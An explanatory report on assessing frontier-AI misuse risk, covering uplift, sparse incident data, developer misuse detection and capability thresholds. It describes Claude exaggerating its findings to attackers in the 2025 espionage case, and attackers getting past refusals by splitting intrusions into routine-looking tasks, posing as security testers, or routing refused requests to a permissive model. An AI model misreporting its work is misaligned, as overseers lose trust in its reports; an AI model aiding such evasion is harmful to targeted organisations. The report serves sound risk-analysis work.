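# Assessing the Misuse Risks of Frontier AI When Attacks Are Rarely Seen and Analysts Disagree

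## What a misuse threat assessment is, and why AI makes one hard

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. They write software, explain laboratory techniques and plan work that takes many steps, and a person who wants to do harm can use these abilities. Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system by a person or group to cause harm, which excludes accidents and systems that act against their makers' wishes. A misuse threat assessment is a reasoned judgement of who might cause such harm, how, how likely it is and how bad it would be. Analysts write it for a decision-maker, meaning the minister, official, regulator or company executive who has to act on it.

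An official learns that a developer will release a model with strong hacking skills next month, and she must advise whether the government should ask the company to restrict it to vetted customers. She needs to know more than the model's score on a hacking test. She needs to know about an actor, such as a criminal gang that locks hospitals' computers and demands a ransom, and about its intent, which is to make money. Analysts have to judge the gang's capability, meaning its skills, staff, funds and tools. They also have to trace the route from choosing a victim to collecting the payment, because a model that speeds up one step changes little if the gang usually fails at another. Then they estimate the likelihood of a successful attack and its consequence for the hospital and its patients. Finally, they must isolate the change due to AI, because the gang existed before the model and a restriction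 can remove only the risk the model adds.

National security analysts often compress these parts into two short formulas. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), a think-tank study of AI and global security, gives them as:

Threat = Intent × Capability

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

Vulnerability covers the weaknesses in computers, institutions or public health that let an attack succeed. Because the factors multiply, a fall in any one of them lowers the risk. Polio vaccination lowered the risk by making populations less susceptible, although the virus still exists. The Federation of American Scientists treats the formulas as rules of thumb because attackers adapt to defences, so the factors do not stay independent. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with phishing,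 the fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords. A gang learns from its first hundred failures, so an analyst who gives attempt 101 the same odds of success as the first will underestimate the risk of an eventual breach. The paper also argues that a capability score is an input to the risk calculation rather than a measure of risk, which has to be expressed in units of likelihood and harm.

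### Baseline risk and uplift

Baseline risk is the risk that would exist without the AI system. Uplift is how much using AI rather than existing tools increases an attacker's chance of success or the harm done. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) splits the risk of a cyberattack into four factors: how many actors try it, how often each tries in a year, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attempt does. The invented figures below show how these factors combine.

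| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs that try this attack | 20 | 25 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 5 | 6 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 2% | 3% |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1.2 million |
| Expected damage per year | $2 million | $5.4 million |

Without AI the gangs make 100 attempts a year and succeed twice. With it they make 150 attempts and succeed 4.5 times on average. The uplift is $3.4 million a year, a factor of 2.7, although no single row above the total grew by more than half. Murray and colleagues call the better odds per attempt "efficacy uplift" and the larger number of attacks "volume uplift". Their "target uplift" is the ability to attack larger and better defended victims, which in this example would show up as more damage per success. A test that measured only the odds per attempt would have shown a factor of 1.5 instead of 2.7.

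The size of the baseline matters as much as the multiplier. A model that doubles a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 adds one chance in 10,000, while one that doubles a yearly risk of 1 in 100 adds one chance in 100. An official who hears only that the risk has doubled cannot tell how much risk the model adds. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) therefore has analysts first set the baseline, for attackers who make little or no use of AI, and then ask experts how far AI would change each factor. This is hard because data for the baseline are often missing too, as Touzet and colleagues note.

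People can also disagree about what to compare a model against. A gang that loses access to one model still has search engines, ordinary hacking software and other companies' models. Developers face the same question when they set a capability threshold, a preset level of ability at which they commit to stronger safeguards. One developer sets its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons at "material uplift" for a non-expert beyond what publicly available research or tools offer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marks the company down for never defining how much uplift is material.

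### Likelihood and confidence

Suppose two analysts each estimate a 5% chance that criminals will use the new model to shut down a hospital within a year. One bases this on several hundred recorded attacks on hospitals and a controlled trial of the model, the other on the opinions of three colleagues. The analysts agree on likelihood (how probable they think the event is), but their judgements differ greatly in analytic confidence (how well founded a judgement is, given the quality of its evidence and reasoning).

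The difference should affect what the official does. A single new report could move the weaker 5% estimate to 0.5% or 30%, so the official has good reason to pay for better evidence and to choose measures that the government can reverse. But this uncertainty doesn't justify treating the risk as smaller than 5%.

Analysts' confidence in assessments of AI misuse is often low. Much of the uncertainty is epistemic, meaning it comes from lack of knowledge rather than from chance. Touzet and colleagues trace it to the shortage of historical data, outside researchers' lack of access to the models, and the way developers build them. An automatic procedure fits billions of numbers to data, so even the developer has no blueprint for predicting a model's behaviour. Experts' estimates of the same risk can differ by a factor of a hundred or more. Some governments have a probability yardstick, an official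 scale that ties words such as "likely" to ranges of percentages. This standardises only how analysts express likelihood, so they still have to state their confidence separately.

### Why the events are hard to see

Attacks that kill many people with biological or chemical agents are rare. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) cites a count of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, of which only the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States caused deaths, killing five people. *From pandemics to preparedness* (2025) reports 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents from 1970 to 2019. The totals differ even though the periods are similar, so the count seems to depend on what the compiler includes. Chemical attacks are more frequent but seldom deadly. *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021* (2025) lists 353 incidents that caused 44 deaths in total.

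Lethal attacks are too rare for their count to reveal a change in risk within any useful time. One lethal bioterrorism incident in 43 years suggests a rate of about 1/43 a year. If attacks arrive at random at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in t years is e^(−λt). The chance of five years without a lethal attack is therefore about 89% at the historical rate, 79% at double that rate, and 31% at ten times that rate. A government that waited for the count to rise could miss a large increase in risk, and a period without attacks after the release of a powerful model is weak evidence that the model is harmless.

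Cyberattacks are far more common, but the people behind them hide. The Federation of American Scientists describes how states may work through contractors, volunteer networks or commercially available tools so that they can deny involvement. Goldstein and Sastry (2024) add in *The PPOu Framework* that if undetected cases differ systematically from detected ones, conclusions drawn from the detected cases will be biased, and collecting more detected cases will not remove the bias. For example, if careless criminals get caught more often than careful ones, a database of arrests will make AI-assisted crime look clumsier than it is.

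It is even harder to establish whether an attacker used AI at all. Developers can inspect what their own customers type and what the model returns, but outsiders depend heavily on what developers publish. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review guided by over 100 experts, cites security analyses by AI companies for its finding that criminals and state-associated groups use AI in cyber operations. It also finds many documented cases of scams, fraud and blackmail with AI-generated content, but little systematic data on how common or severe they are. Even developers cannot always recognize misuse from their logs. When a customer generates a single political article, the developer often cannot know whether the customer will publish it under their own name or through a thousand fake accounts.

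The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can download them and run the model on a private machine, where no company sees or logs the requests. Investigators then rely instead on criminal forums, leaked chats and interviews with offenders. Intelligence agencies may know more, but they classify much of what they learn, so outside analysts can't use or check it.

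Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI abilities grow quickly, but evidence about their risks comes in slowly. A government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

### Plausibility, performance and observed use

Goldstein (Georgetown University) and Sastry (OpenAI) sort the evidence available to analysts into three kinds, whose initials give the PPOu framework its name. Each kind concerns a particular system and a particular misuse.

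Plausibility is whether the system can do the harmful thing at all. Testers usually find out by red-teaming, in which experts play the part of an attacker. In a 2023 exercise, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked a chatbot for pathogens that could cause a pandemic and got four, along with instructions for making them. The result drew attention from policymakers. But nobody had compared the chatbot with a search engine, so the exercise could not show uplift, and Goldstein and Sastry report that later studies that did measure uplift had less clear results. A failed attempt does not prove that the system lacks an ability, because a better prompt, an added software tool or further training might have drawn it out.

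Performance is how well, reliably and cheaply the system does the job compared with the alternatives. In one test of faking public opinion, Kreps and Kriner sent letters to 7,132 state legislators in the United States, some written by people and some by a language model, and counted the replies. Legislators answered the model's letters only a few per cent less often. Few misuses can be tested this directly, because researchers can't give a new model to a propaganda agency, or release a pathogen, to see what happens.

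Observed use is whether people actually misuse the system. For example, AI companies have reported state-associated groups using their tools in cyber operations. Goldstein and Sastry want to know the exact application, the actor and the frequency, because forecasts of all three go wrong. They recount that in the 1980s, US government analysts feared that publishing encryption source code would let the Soviets into American networks, but the threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to escape detection. Similarly, a terrorist group that testers expect to ask a model about chemicals might instead use it to plan timing and travel. Observed use is the most direct of the three kinds of evidence, but it goes out of date quickly, because people who ignored last year's model may use the next one.

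The framework has a blind spot that its creators acknowledge. It reduces uncertainty only about misuses that someone has already thought of.

### Who makes assessments

Developers have the closest view of a model. They can test versions without safeguards, have long practice in drawing out a model's abilities, and see how their own customers behave. But they do not see their rivals' customers or what happens once an output leaves the system, and their staff may lack expertise in particular weapons or crimes. Goldstein and Sastry also point to the commercial pressure to release models after little testing, and to the lack of any independent check that a company's monitoring catches the misuse it is meant to.

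Government AI institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute, have no product to sell and can draw on the state's own specialists. But what they can learn about an unreleased model depends on how much access the developer grants and whether it shares the tools and techniques that bring out the model's full ability. Intelligence agencies are best placed to learn what hostile groups want and plan, which testing a model cannot reveal, but secrecy limits how fully they can explain their reasoning. Universities, think tanks and non-profit research bodies publish methods that others can check and correct. They work mostly from released models and public incidents, and those that developers hire as testers often have to sign non-disclosure agreements.

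Different organisations tend to hold the knowledge of intent, capability and actual use, and analysts have developed four ways of reaching a judgement without all of it. Some start from the misuse that investigators have observed and infer what may be going on unseen. Others start from tests of what models can do, and call for safeguards when the tests cannot rule out danger. Quantitative modellers break an attack into steps, ask experts to put numbers on each, and calculate the expected harm with and without AI. A fourth group of analysts replace the single probability with other descriptions of uncertainty that a decision-maker can still act on.

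## Starting from the misuse that has been observed

A documented attack provides evidence on several parts of a threat assessment at once. It shows that somebody wanted to do harm, got access to a model, found a task worth giving it, and overcame the other obstacles to reaching a victim. A test of a model covers one of those parts, and the tester has to guess which task an attacker would want done. Some analysts therefore judge AI mainly by what attackers have already done with it, and treat other scenarios as hypotheses until a case is documented.

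Another reason to start from observed misuse is that criminals and spies tend to keep methods that work, so their first attacks using AI are likely to be faster versions of attacks that defenders already know. People who invent scenarios can imagine endless misuses. A government that restricts a model over an imagined attack may also remove a real defence, because the same skills that help a gang break into a hospital's computers help the hospital's staff find the weakness first.

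Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argue in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that anyone who claims a downloadable model raises a risk should show how large the risk already was, what defences exist, and what the model adds. For several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons, they found the research too limited to establish the added risk. It can't establish that the added risk is small either, but they put the burden of proof on those who claim an increase.

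US intelligence agencies took a similar view of foreign propaganda. In an election-security update in September 2024, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies, described AI as an accelerant of influence operations but not yet a revolutionary tool. Foreign governments still had to get round the restrictions on commercial AI tools without being caught, or build good models of their own, and then get the material to the right audience.

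On this view, AI mostly magnifies existing threats by helping the same states and gangs use familiar methods faster and more often. If that is right, the best response is often to do ordinary security work sooner, such as fixing known flaws in software. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), a yearly study by the US telecoms company, found that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the critical software flaws that attackers were known to exploit, and that the median fix took 43 days. But a magnified threat can still be large, because small increases multiply.

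### How developers find and report misuse

Among AI developers, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published some of the most detailed accounts of misuse. Its investigations usually begin with a classifier, an automatic filter that scans conversations for signs of prohibited use, or with a lead that its threat intelligence staff are already following. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case from May 2026 in which a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application to make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Because the research was planned at a military research institute, investigators looked further and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it.

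Investigators then have to work out which accounts belong together, because attackers spread their work over many of them. Shared internet connections and login patterns help. In one case Anthropic linked nine accounts to a Russian team writing software for a swarm of attack drones. Eight had done only ordinary freelance work, so anyone who examined those accounts separately would have found nothing suspicious.

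Attribution, or judging who is behind the accounts, rests on clues such as language, nicknames, choice of targets and overlap with other companies' findings. These judgements vary widely in strength. Anthropic considers one espionage operation consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group tied to the Russian state. It could not name an organisation behind another account, which drafted plans for a Chinese anti-torpedo weapon.

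Finally, the company bans the accounts, warns authorities and other firms where it sees fit, and decides what to publish. Anthropic publishes its most notable and novel cases and states that they are not typical. These cases can therefore show that a kind of misuse happens, but not how common it is.

The developer also cannot see some of the misuse it tries to stop. The virologists' platform used a service under which Anthropic keeps no record of the conversations. Its operator later added a mechanism that used a competitor's more permissive model for requests Claude would refuse. In such a case, Anthropic may see the harmless parts of a project while another company's model handles the rest.

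### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. In mid-September 2025 the company detected an operation that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. Over the next ten days it mapped the operation, banned accounts as it identified them and notified victims. The group had targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

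The attackers had built software around Claude Code, a version of Claude that can write programs and run them. A human operator chose a target, and the software split the attack into small jobs for separate copies of Claude. Each job, seen alone, looked like routine security work. The operators posed as employees of legitimate security firms testing a client's defences. Claude mapped networks, looked for weaknesses, tried out stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by value. The operators stepped in at a few decision points, such as approving the move from scouting to breaking in. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human for two to ten minutes.

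Anthropic estimated from the speed and number of requests that AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It also found that Claude's reports to the attackers often exaggerated its results. They included passwords that did not work and public information presented as a critical discovery, so the operators had to check Claude's findings. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

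Outside researchers objected to how little of this they could check. Investigators of a break-in normally publish indicators of compromise, which are traces such as internet addresses and file signatures that other defenders can search for on their own systems, but the report contained none. CyberScoop reported criticism from Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, who added that the techniques were all off-the-shelf. The missing indicators were also the first complaint in the University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*. SC Media, a security trade publication, pointed out that statements from victims, confirmation by a government agency or analysis by an independent firm would have helped, but that their absence did not invalidate the claims.

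Others questioned the company's motives. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator alarmed by the case that people who wanted "regulatory capture" were manipulating him, according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. He meant that Anthropic stood to gain from rules that would burden its rivals, including Meta. A developer can also profit from making its models look powerful, or lose customers by admitting that spies used them. These incentives are a good reason to want corroboration, but they aren't evidence that the attack didn't happen.

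Anthropic and Beaumont agree that the group used off-the-shelf tools. Anthropic wrote that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source testing tools, and concluded that other attackers could soon copy the method because nothing in it was hard to obtain. Beaumont argued that defenders already have ways to detect such techniques.

The figure of 80 to 90% measures the share of the work Claude did, not uplift. Anthropic inferred it from activity on its own service and could not see what the operators did elsewhere. A well-funded state group might have broken into the same handful of organisations without Claude by using more staff. In that case Claude saved it labour, which matters if the group uses that labour to attack more targets. To estimate the uplift, an analyst would need to know how many organisations the group could attack in a comparable period without Claude, and Anthropic does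 not give that number.

### The threat report of September 2026

Anthropic's 2026 report covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, from hacking and fraud to surveillance, weapons and biology. All but one, a case of model copying, involved models below the company's most capable classes, Fable and Mythos. This time the company published indicators of compromise for several of the hacking cases, which partly addresses the earlier complaint. Four of those cases show the range.

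| Attacker, as Anthropic describes it | Use of AI | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage group | Rebuilt its malicious software whenever security products detected it | Targeted more than 20 organisations; stole over 300,000 national identity records from one |
| Suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion gang | Explored victims' systems, wrote scripts and extracted data | Took data on about 200 client organisations from a single software company |
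| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | Searched security products for unknown flaws around the clock | Targeted about 50 organisations; found more than a dozen possible new flaws in one month |
| A single French-speaking political activist | Developed an attack on a previously undocumented WordPress flaw | Broke into at least four websites; took about 140,000 records from a campaign platform |

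Much of this fits the view that AI magnifies existing threats. Russian spies, extortion gangs and political hackers were active before Claude existed, and they still steal passwords, send fraudulent emails and threaten to leak data, but they now work faster. One intruder went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

The activist and the students fit it less well. Anthropic argues that people no longer need to be highly skilled to carry out sophisticated attacks, because individuals now sustain campaigns that would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. If so, AI is creating new capable attackers as well as speeding up existing ones. The evidence for this is suggestive but not conclusive. One of the students had interned at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job, so was hardly a novice.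 Nobody observed what the activist could have done without AI. Only a controlled trial, in which some people have the model and others don't, can directly measure how much the model helps.

Help with one step may not produce a working attack, as the weapons cases illustrate. A group in northern Yemen used several copies of Claude as a small engineering team to write guidance software for rockets. The group test-fired a rocket and, within hours, asked Claude why the test had failed. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon.

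Observed misuse is hardest to interpret in biology. Anthropic describes five projects: one on a mosquito-borne virus, one on adapting bird flu to mammals, one on the virus family that includes smallpox, and two on venoms and toxins. The people involved were working scientists, some in state-supported programmes, and their experiments could support either a vaccine or a weapon. Anthropic does not assert that they intended harm. The bird flu researcher had only older, weaker models, and Anthropic judged the models' contribution mostly clerical. A separate 30-day check of activity linked to adversarial states' institutions found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

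Anthropic withheld the institutions' names, the countries and some technical details, partly to protect the scientists, so outsiders can't test its reading of the cases. The company takes them as evidence that state-linked researchers evade its controls to do dual-use work, which has both peaceful and harmful applications. It does not take them as a sign that an AI-assisted biological attack is imminent. An analyst who counts the five cases as attempted attacks claims more than Anthropic does.

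### What incident statistics add

Case reports show which attacks are possible, but an official also needs to know how common they are. Verizon's 2026 Data Breach Investigations Report covers more than 31,000 security incidents, including over 22,000 confirmed data breaches. Its data come from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and forensic firms. The most common way in was exploiting software flaws, which attackers did in 31% of breaches, while stolen passwords fell to 13%. Ransomware was involved in 48% of breaches.

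These totals don't show how much AI contributed. Investigators can often establish which flaw an intruder used, but not whether a chatbot helped to find it. The Devdiscourse headline *AI-related data breaches surpass stolen credentials in cyber incidents, Verizon report says* is wrong, because the 31% includes every breach that began with a software flaw, with or without AI. IBM, which sells security services, estimates AI's share directly in *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026), based on research with 602 organisations. But victims seldom see an attacker's conversations with a model, so any such estimate depends heavily on what the researchers count as a sign of AI.

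Verizon relied on Anthropic for its findings on attackers' use of AI. The sample was 793 Claude users whom Anthropic had sanctioned, according to the security blog jcmunera (2026). The median attacker sought help with 15 known techniques. Verizon found 55 existing examples that did the same job as the typical piece of AI-assisted malicious software, and fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved techniques with one known example or none. These figures are the best statistical support for the view that AI magnifies existing threats, but they do not independently confirm Anthropic's own reporting, since both are based on the users Anthropic caught.

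The two sources also differ in date. Verizon counted incidents up to 31 October 2025, and acknowledges early signs in 2026 that attackers are using AI more to find and exploit flaws. Anthropic's report, which described the students' search for unknown flaws, came later. The sources may therefore disagree about novelty because attackers changed within a year, or because Verizon describes typical users and Anthropic describes a selection of the most striking ones.

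Anthropic staff looked for a trend in the same kind of data in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which analysed 832 accounts that the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking techniques, and gave each attacker a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds up the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. Multiplying the three, as the usual risk formulas do, would reduce the score to zero if there was a missing victim or an unclear motive. Adding them avoids this, but the resulting score measures how worrying a case is and can't serve as a probability of attack.

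Most of the attackers used Claude to prepare. About 67% had help writing malicious software, but only 6.5% used the model to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. The share that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues think this rise was mainly real, noting that more attackers were asking for help inside networks they had already entered, but they say better detection may also have contributed.

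Better detection could in principle explain the whole increase. In an invented example, each half-year has the same 200 low-risk attackers and 250 more serious ones, and the company always catches half of the low-risk group. If it catches 20% of the serious attackers in the first half-year and 50% in the second, its records show 100 low-risk and 50 serious cases, then 100 and 125. The serious share rises from 33% to 56% even though the attackers have not changed. A trend in detected misuse is therefore hard to interpret without an estimate of the detection rate.

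### What few or no events can prove

The same problem affects estimates of the total. If investigators have seen ten campaigns of some kind, the true number is about 20 if they detect half of all campaigns, but about 200 if they detect 5%. The ten known cases are a minimum, and any higher estimate depends on a detection rate that hardly anyone has measured.

For mass-casualty attacks the count may be zero. An official might reason that chatbots have been in wide use for four years without an AI-assisted attack of this kind, so the danger must be small. The standard way to test this is to ask how high the yearly rate could be before four quiet years became a surprise. By the earlier formula, the chance of no attack in four years is e^(−4λ), where λ is the yearly rate. Setting this to 5% gives:

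λ = ln(20) / 4 ≈ 3 / 4 = 0.75 attacks a year

The 95% upper bound is 0.75 attacks a year, because any higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of producing no attacks in that time. But that is three attacks every four years, which no government would call safe. Waiting would bring the bound down to one attack a century only after about 300 years without an attack.

Those who rely on observed misuse can reasonably reply that the count need not start with the first chatbot. The historical record of one lethal bioterrorism incident in 43 years gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.11 a year, roughly a seventh of the bound from four years with none. The record also contains many failures. The 353 recorded chemical incidents killed 44 people in total, so no single incident killed more than that. If the incidents were comparable, the chance that an attempt kills more than 44 people is probably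 below 1%. Anyone whose estimate implies frequent mass-casualty attacks has to explain why so many earlier attempts killed so few people.

But AI may change the conditions that produced this record. Few people tried, and most who tried failed, but the totals don't show why. Advice from a model would not remove the obstacle if people lacked materials, hands-on skill or any wish to use such weapons, but AI may be lowering the barrier if they lacked knowledge. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists in the 1990s, and its attempts with biological agents still failed. Sceptics take this as evidence that knowledge was not enough. Others think the sect's scientists made mistakes that a competent adviser might have caught.

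The absence of lethal attacks in recent years helps a little in choosing between these positions. Suppose an analyst thinks it equally likely that AI has left the historical rate of 1/43 a year unchanged or has raised it tenfold. The chance of four years without a lethal attack is 91% at the old rate and 39% at the higher one, so after four such years she should lower her probability of a tenfold rise from 50% to about 30%. If she had compared the old rate with a doubling instead, her probability of a doubling would have fallen from 50% to only 48%.

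The terrorism record also leaves out states. The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science, but it appears in no count of terrorist incidents. The biology cases that Anthropic published in 2026 mostly concern state-linked laboratories, and analysts can learn little about those from a long history of failed terrorist attacks.

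## Starting from what models can do, and acting when danger cannot be ruled out

Testing a new model before its release can show what it will let people do, which records of past attacks cannot. Analysts who start from these tests want developers and governments to act on the results before anyone is harmed. Their case is strongest for harm that nobody can undo, because a government that waits for the first catastrophe has already failed to prevent it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company uses to decide when a model needs extra protection, covers dangers that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The danger must also be one that older tools could not create, and its harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

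The time available to react depends partly on how the developer releases the model. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that biological and cyber misuse is relatively low-stakes when customers reach a model through the company's own servers, because small-scale misuse will probably come first and the developer can then withdraw the model. This is a fair argument for waiting when attacks build up gradually, as fraud and ransomware do. It fails for open-weight models, because nobody can recall downloaded copies. It is also weak for a weapon that someone needs to build only once, since withdrawing a model does not take back the advice it has already given.

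Precaution can also be cheap compared with the harm it might prevent. Suppose that safeguards cost $50 million a year and would halve the risk of an attack that does $100 billion of damage. If p is the yearly chance of such an attack, the safeguards are worth their cost when:

p × 0.5 × $100 billion > $50 million

In this invented example, the safeguards are worth having if p is above 0.1%, so an official does not need to know whether it is 0.5% or 5%.

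### From a threat scenario to a safeguard

The procedure begins with a threat scenario, such as a person with basic technical training trying to make a known biological weapon. Analysts then work out where such people usually fail, because a model's help matters most there. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that biosecurity specialists told the company this work demands much knowledge and skill, often goes wrong, and usually has one or more bottlenecks. They expected models to contribute mainly by helping with long processes over many conversations. The capability that matters is therefore this sustained help, not reciting facts anyone can look up, such as the formula of a nerve agent.

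The developer next defines the dangerous capability as a capability threshold. OpenAI has two levels. A model reaches "High" in biology and chemistry if, compared with the tools of 2021, it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can make a biological agent from start to finish with laboratory equipment and no human help. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development as well. OpenAI fixes the comparison at 2021 because a long series of small improvements might never cross the threshold if each model were compared only with the one before.

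OpenAI then evaluates the model's capabilities with automated tests, deciding in advance which scores would indicate that it may have reached a threshold. Testers use a version that rarely refuses, with the best settings and software tools, because a determined attacker may get around refusals. If the company plans to publish the model's parameters, testers should also try training it further, as an attacker could. If the automated results are inconclusive, OpenAI can commission slower work such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies.

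An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results. It can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for more research. The company's leaders accept or reject the group's recommendations on safeguards, and a committee of the board oversees the leaders' decisions.

The rule for doubtful cases determines who has the burden of proof. In May 2025 Anthropic required stronger safeguards for any model that had reached a threshold or that it had not yet shown to be sufficiently far below one. Anyone who wanted to release a model without the extra safeguards therefore had to provide evidence, whereas Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues would require it from anyone who claims that risk has increased.

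### What a test can show

Some tests are good at showing that a model is harmless, and others at showing that it is dangerous. A screening test checks for something a model would need to help an attacker, such as knowledge of virology. A model that fails badly is unlikely to be much help, but one that passes may still be harmless, because an attacker also needs materials and practical skill. A demonstration tests directly whether a model can help with an attack or carry one out. If novices with a model complete laboratory work that similar novices without it cannot, or if a model breaks into a well-defended network unaided, the capability is real, but a failed demonstration does not rule it out.

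OpenAI treats every test result as a lower bound on a model's ability, because testers may not have drawn out all of it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives an example. The biosecurity group SecureBio was testing ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and runs code for its user, when the product apparently changed. It began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning instead of searching at length, and on some tests it scored below an older model, o3. If the testers had missed the change, they might have concluded that the new system was weaker.

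Screening tests lose much of their value as models improve. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model could help a novice build a weapon. A model with that ability would pass a certain knowledge test 98% of the time. How much she learns from the result depends on how often harmless models also pass.

| | 20% of harmless models pass | 90% of harmless models pass |
|---|---|---|
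| Chance the model is dangerous if it fails | 0.3% | 2% |
| Chance the model is dangerous if it passes | 35% | 11% |

A test is informative whether a model passes or fails, as long as few harmless models pass it. If nearly all of them pass, the test is saturated, and a pass is little evidence that a model is dangerous. A fail would still be reassuring, but models hardly ever fail. On one set of 350 virology questions in OpenAI's tests, every model beat the average human score of 40%, including GPT-4o, which was already more than a year old.

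Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in judging biological risk. The company's models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer make a strong argument that the risk is low, but passing those tests is not a strong argument that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models become available before such studies finish.

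### How developers worded their decisions

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with its AI Safety Level 3 safeguards, which are meant for models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 crossed this threshold, but wrote that it "could not rule out" the need for the safeguards. The model clearly outperformed its predecessor on tasks related to such weapons, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. Claude Sonnet 4 improved more modestly in the same evaluations and did not come near the threshold, so the tests could still rule out the need for the safeguards in some models.

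The safeguards included filters that scan requests and answers for help with biological weapons, payments to people who report ways round the filters, and stronger protection against theft of the model. Anthropic also wanted practice in running them before they became essential, and reserved the right to remove them if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. Anthropic described what it did not know, but did not state how likely it was that the model could help build a weapon. Someone who put that likelihood at 5% could have accepted the wording as readily as someone who put it at 60%.

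Two months later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry. It wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and called the decision precautionary. Its earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and OpenAI reasoned that small improvements could together bring a model to it.

The test results were mixed. ChatGPT agent did better than most PhD scientists on questions about practical know-how, but worse than the median expert at correcting faulty laboratory instructions. SecureBio found it roughly equal to o3 except on tasks that required gathering information from many sources. It correctly answered four of ten very hard questions of that kind, while o3 averaged 1.5. Seven experts who each spent three to five hours with it thought it could help graduate students considerably, but they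 also found mistakes that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

OpenAI had said only that it would act as if the model could give novices meaningful assistance, though Fortune (2025) reported the rating as meaning that it could. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, defended the decision in *Risky Business* as the kind of precaution that new technologies call for. OpenAI repeated its statement almost word for word for GPT-5. The AI Lab Watch post *ChatGPT Agent* pointed out that, for the first time, OpenAI's claim that a system was safe depended on its safeguards and not just on the model's limits. An assessor of such a system has to judge both what the model can do and whether its safeguards will work.

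A developer can also find that a model is dangerous but still below a threshold. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but that it had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Both judgements can be true because a model might save a well-funded group a great deal of time on known methods without enabling the group to create something new. An official who hears only that the model is below the threshold would not learn that it could still significantly help such a group.

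In August and September 2026, OpenAI's statements on whether GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity moved from doubt to a positive finding. On 7 August, after a few days of evaluations, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule this out. It expanded testing, paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements and planned to slow the model's development, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) referred to "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the threshold.

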